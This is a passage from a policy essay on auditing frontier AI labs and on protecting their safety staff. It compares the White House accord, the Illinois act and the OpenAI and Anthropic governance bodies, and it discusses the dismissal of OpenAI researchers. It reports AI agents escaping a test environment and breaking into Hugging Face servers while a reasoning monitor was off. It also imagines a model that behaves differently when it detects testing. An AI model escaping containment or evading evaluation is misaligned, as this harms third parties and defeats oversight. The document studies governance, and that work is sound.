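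House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Illinois act lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if the federal requirements for incident reports and independent audits are at least as strict. The White House accord would be a poor substitute because it is voluntary and has no system for reporting incidents to the government.

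Labs now have to prepare for two arrangements, the accord and the Illinois act. Neither covers all six parts of an appointment.

| Part of the appointment | White House accord | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company hires the auditor, but the accord does not say who at the company decides | The developer hires the auditor, without state approval |
| Pay and budget | No rule | The developer pays, and the fee cannot depend on the result |
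| Removal | No rule | No rule |
| Length of service | No rule | A yearly audit, with no limit on how often the same firm can do it |
| Reports | To an independent board committee | To the developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |
| Access and qualifications | No rule beyond "independent" | Access to necessary materials, with some experience of AI safety experts required |

The two arrangements would work better together than alone. The accord involves the board but does not require publication. The Illinois act does require it, but does not mention a board committee. A lab that followed both could have its committee choose the auditor, receive the full report and approve any redactions, though neither document requires this.

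### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing but does not sell audits.

The paper argues that outsiders check AI less rigorously than they check company accounts, consumer products or food. Existing assessments often examine one model and leave out the company's wider practices, such as how it protects its models from theft. Outside testers may have little time and often depend on information the lab chooses to give them. Publishing more information would help only partly, because some evidence is legitimately secret and much of it takes an expert to interpret.

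Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels" to make audits easier to compare. A higher level gives readers more reason to trust an audit's conclusion.

- *Level 1* is an audit of particular AI systems over a limited period. It resembles the best outside assessments that labs already allow.
- *Level 2* gives auditors more confidential information and more insight into how the company works, so they rely less on its word.
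- *Level 3* requires deeper access and more continuous checking.
- *Level 4* is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. It could help countries check that others were keeping to an AI treaty.

The paper recommends Level 1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels will need better verification methods. For example, an auditor would need a way to confirm that a lab was not training another model on hidden computers.

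The Illinois audit falls between the first two levels. It covers the lab's internal controls, which goes beyond testing one model. But the auditor may have to rely heavily on documents the lab provides, and the act does not require the auditor to look for deliberate deception.

In DeAngelo's terms, the levels mostly concern the chance that an auditor will find a fault. Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to protect the chance that the auditor will report it. They propose disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people moving between a lab and an audit firm, and standard contracts to limit a lab's influence over what the auditor examines. They also encourage experiments with ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

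Standard contracts are probably the easiest of these ideas to adopt quickly. If every lab had to accept the same terms on access, scope and early dismissal, an auditor could not win business by offering weaker ones. Waiting periods would be harder to adopt because they would shrink an already small pool of experts while demand for auditors was rising.

### Whether labs can find qualified auditors

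The main practical objection to compulsory audits is that the standards don't exist yet and there are too few qualified auditors. The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but experts have not agreed on how to measure many of the risks. Without such agreement, one auditor might spend six months trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon, another might spend a week reading the lab's own test results, and both could report that the lab had complied.

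A weak audit can also be worse than none if people trust it. Customers might use a model for more sensitive work, or a regulator might inspect the lab less closely, because an auditor had approved it.

The act's requirements for auditors are fairly loose. A firm must show that it is competent, including that it has employed or contracted people with technical expertise in AI safety. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists. The loose requirements make it easier to find enough auditors, but the specialists might have little say over the final report.

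Supporters of audits can reply that firms will not train auditors until somebody has to hire them. MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, says in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the delay in Illinois gives the field about a year and a half from the bill's passage to develop the expertise it needs. Companies have much less time under the White House accord, in which they agreed on December 3 to hire auditors by the end of the month.

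The history of financial auditing gives some support to both sides. Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public in 1933, but American accountants did not issue their first formal statement on auditing procedures until 1939. In the meantime, auditors approved the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, even though about $19 million of its assets did not exist. They had not checked the stock in its warehouses. The scandal led the profession to make such checks standard. Compulsory audits helped create better standards, but partly through a failure that cost investors money. The first major failure that auditors miss at an AI lab could do much more harm.

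There is a way to start before experts agree on everything. Some questions need no agreement about how much risk is acceptable:

- Did the lab run every test that its framework requires before it released the model?
- Did it test the same version that it released?
- Do its published results match the original records?
- Did anyone change a pass mark after seeing the results?

An auditor with enough access could answer these questions now from records. Deciding whether the tests were good enough, or the model safe enough to release, is harder and takes specialist judgment. If audit reports separated the two kinds of question, readers could see which conclusions rested on records and which on an auditor's opinion.

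Auditors need good records to answer even the simpler questions. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act needs stronger requirements for independent verification and for records made as events happen. An auditor who arrives in December cannot easily reconstruct why managers approved a release in March if nobody wrote down the reasons. By then, the lab might also have deleted the test results or replaced the model. A rule requiring labs to keep this evidence would help every later auditor, whoever chose them.

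### Who should write the standards

Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, public methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of audit quality. She also supports accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that an audit firm is competent and impartial. As a sign of progress, she cites a new service from the AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents.

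All three organisations have a stake in the growth of this market. Their experience is still useful, and repeating tests every quarter suits products that change quickly. But tests of a business's AI agents do not show whether an AI lab would notice that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. A body that accredits auditors of the most advanced labs would need its own tests of the auditors' competence. It could give each audit firm a model with hidden dangerous behaviours and see how many the firm found.

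Accreditation could also make the shortage of auditors worse. If qualifying took years and millions of dollars, small research groups with better technical skills might stay out, leaving large firms with little competition. Desai similarly warns that audits should not become too expensive for smaller AI developers. Provisional accreditation could help new audit firms, provided an experienced reviewer repeated part of their work.

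It is still unclear who would control the standards body. Under the accord, the six companies will meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They know the technology better than anyone, and standards written without them might require tests that do not work. But companies that write the standards for their own audits can leave out requirements they would find hard to meet. Accounting firms had a similar arrangement until Congress created the PCAOB.

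A standards body for AI audits could take technical advice from the labs but give the final vote to people with no financial ties to labs or audit firms. A compulsory fee on the labs could fund the body. The government would probably still appoint its members, and the SEC's recent treatment of the PCAOB shows how quickly a government can replace a board's members. Fixed, overlapping terms would slow turnover, though a president or regulator with the power to dismiss members could still remove them before their terms end.

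## Safety staff and safety officers inside AI labs

An outside auditor may spend only a few weeks a year at an AI lab, while the lab's own safety staff are there when engineers train a model and when managers decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they are ordinary employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have created bodies that are partly independent of management, but their published powers cover models and board seats, not hiring or dismissing safety staff.

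### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit still controls the company that builds its models. When OpenAI reorganised that company in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit's board, not the company's. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

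The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all board meetings and must receive the same information as directors. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, was the first chair under the new terms. The committee had four members, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan.

OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These duties resemble the notice a president must give Congress before removing an inspector general, but they protect the committee's powers rather than anyone's job.

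Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He said the company had not objected. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the reorganisation, quoted this testimony as an encouraging sign, but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted.

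The group also found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time, so they probably rely on the company's employees for most of their information. They could ask for more help, because the company must lend the non-profit the employees it reasonably needs, and the non-profit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

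The committee can use its power to halt a release well only if it hears about problems. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it was not required. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier warning signs.

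Its independence is also limited by who sits on the non-profit's board. In September 2026 Kolter was the only member who was not also a director of the company. OpenAI had agreed to have a second such member by late October but had not yet named one. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was an OpenAI customer.

No term in the California memorandum covers who hires, pays or dismisses OpenAI's safety staff. Unless OpenAI has a private rule against this, its managers can make those decisions without asking the committee.

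### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first safety policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from early 2026, describes the officer as a staff member who carries out the policy, checks major contracts against it and ensures that safety work has enough resources.

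The officer and the chief executive together approve Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its most capable models. They also make the final decision on any model development or release plans that depend on those reports. They then send the decision, the report and any internal criticism of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

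Anthropic's board and the Trust normally hear about the decision after it is made. A report needs their approval only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models.

Requiring two approvals gives the officer something close to a veto, which neither a bank's risk officer nor an inspector general has. But version 3.0's rules on risk reports and governance do not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who appoints the officer, sets their pay or can dismiss them. If the chief executive can do all three, the veto depends on the officer's willingness to risk losing the job.

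Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy protects staff who report that the company has broken it. They can report anonymously, to more than one person, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one person who receives it must be a board member. These protections don't cover many serious disagreements, because no rule has been broken. For example, an officer may think a test is too easy even though the policy permits it.

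Anthropic gave the Trust a larger role in April 2026. The Trust can now ask for outsiders to review a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The Trust also gets regular briefings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4, which took effect in July.

The Trust kept its power over the board after Anthropic's listing in November. In July Anthropic (2026) announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee, so the Trust can choose its own members without asking investors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October. Of the other three trustees, one runs a health charity, one runs a national security think tank and one teaches physics at Harvard.

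Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds can probably tell whether a chief executive is treating a safety officer fairly, but they would need technical advice to judge whether the officer is right about a model.

The Trust can only replace directors, so it would also probably act too slowly if the chief executive dismissed the officer a week before a release. Directors could act faster if Anthropic required their consent to the dismissal.

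The founders' special share carries just over half of the votes on most other matters. Lichtenberg explains that it disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so its influence could grow as founders leave.

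### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety staff are employees of Google, a large company with many other businesses. In 2025 DeepMind described two internal councils that review its work, one led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's non-profit or Anthropic's Trust.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed in the United States, so it must have an independent audit committee under Rule 10A-3. But the rule would not protect the job of a Google DeepMind researcher who objected to a release.

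### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper said OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that advise OpenAI, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

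OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

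Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher with permission to talk to an outside evaluator can still tell it something confidential, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the matter without seeing what the researchers sent, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

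The dispute shows that OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers and leave the public with two conflicting stories. If a committee independent of management had examined the evidence first, its decision would have been more credible, whichever side it favoured. The dispute does not show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising safety concerns. Nor does it prove that removal protection would have saved the researchers' jobs, since any sensible protection would let a lab dismiss someone who leaked secrets.

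The protections for bank risk officers and inspectors general would not have covered these researchers, because they apply only to the person in charge, not the staff. A lab could extend them by requiring the head of safety's consent before management dismisses anyone on the safety team, with an appeal to a board committee. Requiring the committee to approve every dismissal would be slow and make it harder to remove people who do poor work.

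California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to safety staff at large AI developers. It bars these companies from punishing them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law's list of protected reports does not include reports to private organisations such as METR.

Researchers who think they could lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator will find fewer faults. A lab could reduce this risk by agreeing with the evaluator in advance, in writing, which staff can talk to the evaluator and what they can share. It would also make a real leak easier to prove.

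### A proposal for internal auditors

A lab could also employ people to check whether its safety work is done properly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. It was written for Arcadia Impact, a London AI governance organisation.

Internal auditors would not replace the people who test models. They would check whether the tests, safeguards and decisions worked as the lab had promised. Gomez and colleagues divide this into three levels:

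- *The model.* Auditors check whether tests reveal what the model can really do, and whether its safeguards block dangerous requests.
- *The systems around it.* They check, for example, who can use an unreleased model and whether monitoring software notices misuse.
- *Governance.* They check whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and whether warnings reach the board.

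The Hugging Face break-in involved a fault that the second kind of audit might catch. OpenAI had stressed the value of software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but admitted that this software was not running on the tests involved. An auditor could find such a gap by comparing a list of tests with a list of what the software was monitoring, without a deep understanding of the model.

A chief audit executive would lead the internal audits and report directly to the board. This executive would propose an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. The 2024 standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body, call for the board to authorise the chief audit executive's appointment and removal. A lab that followed these standards would give its chief audit executive more protection than OpenAI's and Anthropic's published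 rules give their safety staff.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit function. Employees would know the lab well and could see secret material with less risk of a leak, but outsiders might object that the lab was auditing itself. An outside firm would look more independent, but would know less about the lab and might also want to sell it other services. They favour a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists when needed.

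Staff who move from a safety team to the audit team should wait before auditing anything they recently helped to design. This could be hard to follow at a lab where only a few people understand a particular safeguard.

Auditors would need four kinds of information. Written policies and organisation charts show how the lab should work, and internal reports show how it designed its controls. Interviews and incident records give a better idea of what happens in practice. The most revealing and sensitive material is technical, such as code, test results and records of how people use a model.

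Labs could limit who sees the most sensitive material, make auditors read it in a secure room, or give them access only for a set time. In the mixed arrangement, perhaps only the chief audit executive would see this material, and the outside specialists would rely on that person's answers. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models in roughly this way, basing its conclusions mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed questions. With this approach, the specialists' findings are only as reliable as the answers they get, so it matters even more who can dismiss the chief audit executive.

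Internal audit is also slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could be three releases out of date before the next audit. They suggest auditing governance yearly, because it changes slowly, and the riskiest technical areas more often. Even the paper's rapid reviews would take six to eight weeks. Internal audit could show that a lab keeps ignoring its head of safety, but it usually wouldn't finish in time to settle an argument over next week's release.

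### The case for letting lab leaders choose

Few people can test the most advanced models well, and many of them already work at the labs. A chief executive or research director may know which candidates have found real problems and which only write well about them. A board committee of doctors, bankers and retired officials would struggle to tell them apart. If it chose badly, the lab would have an independent head of safety who missed most of the danger. This risk is worth taking seriously because, in Vannutelli's study of Italian towns, independent auditors had more effect where they had more expertise.

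Trust is another reason, because safety staff may see a model's weights, unreleased research and evidence of how to misuse the model. Chan reported that OpenAI defended its dismissals by saying its work depends on "a high degree of trust". Engineers may also be more open with a colleague than with someone they think the board sent to watch them, and a head of safety who hears about problems early can often get them fixed without a formal dispute.

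The best researchers may also care a lot about who they work for. Many could earn as much building products, but choose safety work because they think AI is dangerous and believe a particular lab is trying to handle it well. Leaders who share those beliefs can recruit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with hiring people and working to establish a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers it inadequate. A committee could not easily create such a culture by approving appointments.

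A shared mission can also make it harder to object. A researcher who believes the world will be safer if their lab stays ahead of less careful competitors may see every delay as morally as well as commercially harmful. That gives them an honourable reason to accept weaker evidence, even if they are neither greedy nor afraid of the chief executive. This is close to what Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called moral seduction.

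Shares and friendships add to the problem. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy bars anyone who works on an outside review, and everyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family or romantic relationship or shared living arrangement with anyone there. A lab could hardly apply these rules to all its safety staff, because employees often own shares and make friends at work. But if such ties could distort an outsider's review, they could also distort an employee's.

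People also choose when to leave. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 40 of whom think it releases models too quickly. If a quarter of these critics leave each year, and the lab replaces them with people who agree with its leaders, only about 17 critics will remain after three years. The lab would not have dismissed anyone for disagreeing, and its leaders might sincerely report that most of their safety staff supported them.

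A strong sense of mission can also have the opposite effect, because somebody who took a job to prevent a disaster may be more willing to lose it than somebody who took it for the money. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed made their complaints public, and two of them described the dispute in terms of doing their job or protecting safety. The effect probably depends on whether a researcher is committed to safety in general or to the success of one lab.

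These arguments are much stronger for hiring than for dismissal. Expertise and personal trust help a leader pick good people, but they are less relevant when the leader wants to remove someone who has just objected to a release, because the leader now has a stake in the decision. A reasonable arrangement would let the head of safety hire researchers and let the chief executive propose a head of safety, but require a board committee to approve that person's appointment and removal. The committee could pay outside experts to advise it on candidates.

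### A head of safety who wants a delay

A hypothetical case illustrates how much the rules on dismissal can matter. A lab plans to release a model on March 15. The model has passed its safety tests for cyberattack assistance, but on March 1 the head of safety finds signs that it behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. She asks for four weeks to run better tests.

The chief executive expects the model to earn $10 million a day, so the delay would cost about $280 million in revenue. He also thinks she is too cautious, since she asked to delay four of the last five releases. On March 2 he decides he wants her gone.

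Under ordinary employment in California, he can usually dismiss her that afternoon without giving a reason. Her deputy, who has just seen her dismissed, takes over and approves the release. The directors may hear only that she has left. SB 53 might protect her because she had reported a danger to her boss, and she could ask a court for a temporary order. But the lab would argue that it dismissed her for poor judgment, and she would have less than two weeks to persuade a judge otherwise.

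Now suppose the lab has adopted the strongest rules for bank risk officers, which combine the OCC's guidelines with the Basel principles. The chief executive needs a board committee's consent to dismiss the safety officer, and she must tell the committee about their disagreement. The committee meets on March 5 and hears from each of them separately. If it refuses, she keeps her job. If it agrees, the chief executive can dismiss her that day, but the lab must announce her departure and explain it to a regulator.

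The bank rules alone would not stop the release. The committee could decide that the safety officer was doing her job well and still side with the chief executive about the model. If the lab had copied only Regulation YY, it could dismiss her without asking the committee.

Rules borrowed from inspectors general would give a lab's safety officer more time in her job. Two-thirds of the board, or six directors on a board of nine, would have to agree to remove her. If they agreed on March 4, the lab would have to send detailed reasons to an outside body, such as a regulator, and wait 30 days, until April 3, before removing her. If she had also sent an urgent warning on March 2, the chief executive would have to pass it on unchanged by March 9.

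| | Ordinary employment | Bank rules | Inspector general rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to dismiss her | Nobody else | A board committee | Two-thirds of the board |
| Earliest day she could leave | March 2 | March 5 | April 3 |
| Who must hear her warning before the release | Nobody else | The committee | The outside body |
| Could the release still happen on March 15? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

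The extra month would let her finish the new tests by March 29, provided nobody cut off her access to the model. But customers would have been using it for two weeks by then. If the tests showed it was dangerous, the lab could withdraw it unless it had published the weights.

The chief executive may also be right about her, since four requests for delay in five releases could mean either that the lab is reckless or that she is a poor judge of risk. A well-informed committee could replace a bad head of safety within days under the bank rules, but under the inspector general rules she would stay for another month even if all nine directors had lost confidence in her. Staff might stop taking her advice seriously during that month.

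OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could help in this case because it can halt a release even when a model has passed its tests. It could postpone the release on March 3 and decide later who was right. But OpenAI's published terms with California don't require the company to get the committee's consent before dismissing a head of safety. If the company had already dismissed her, the committee might never learn that there was a reason to postpone the release.
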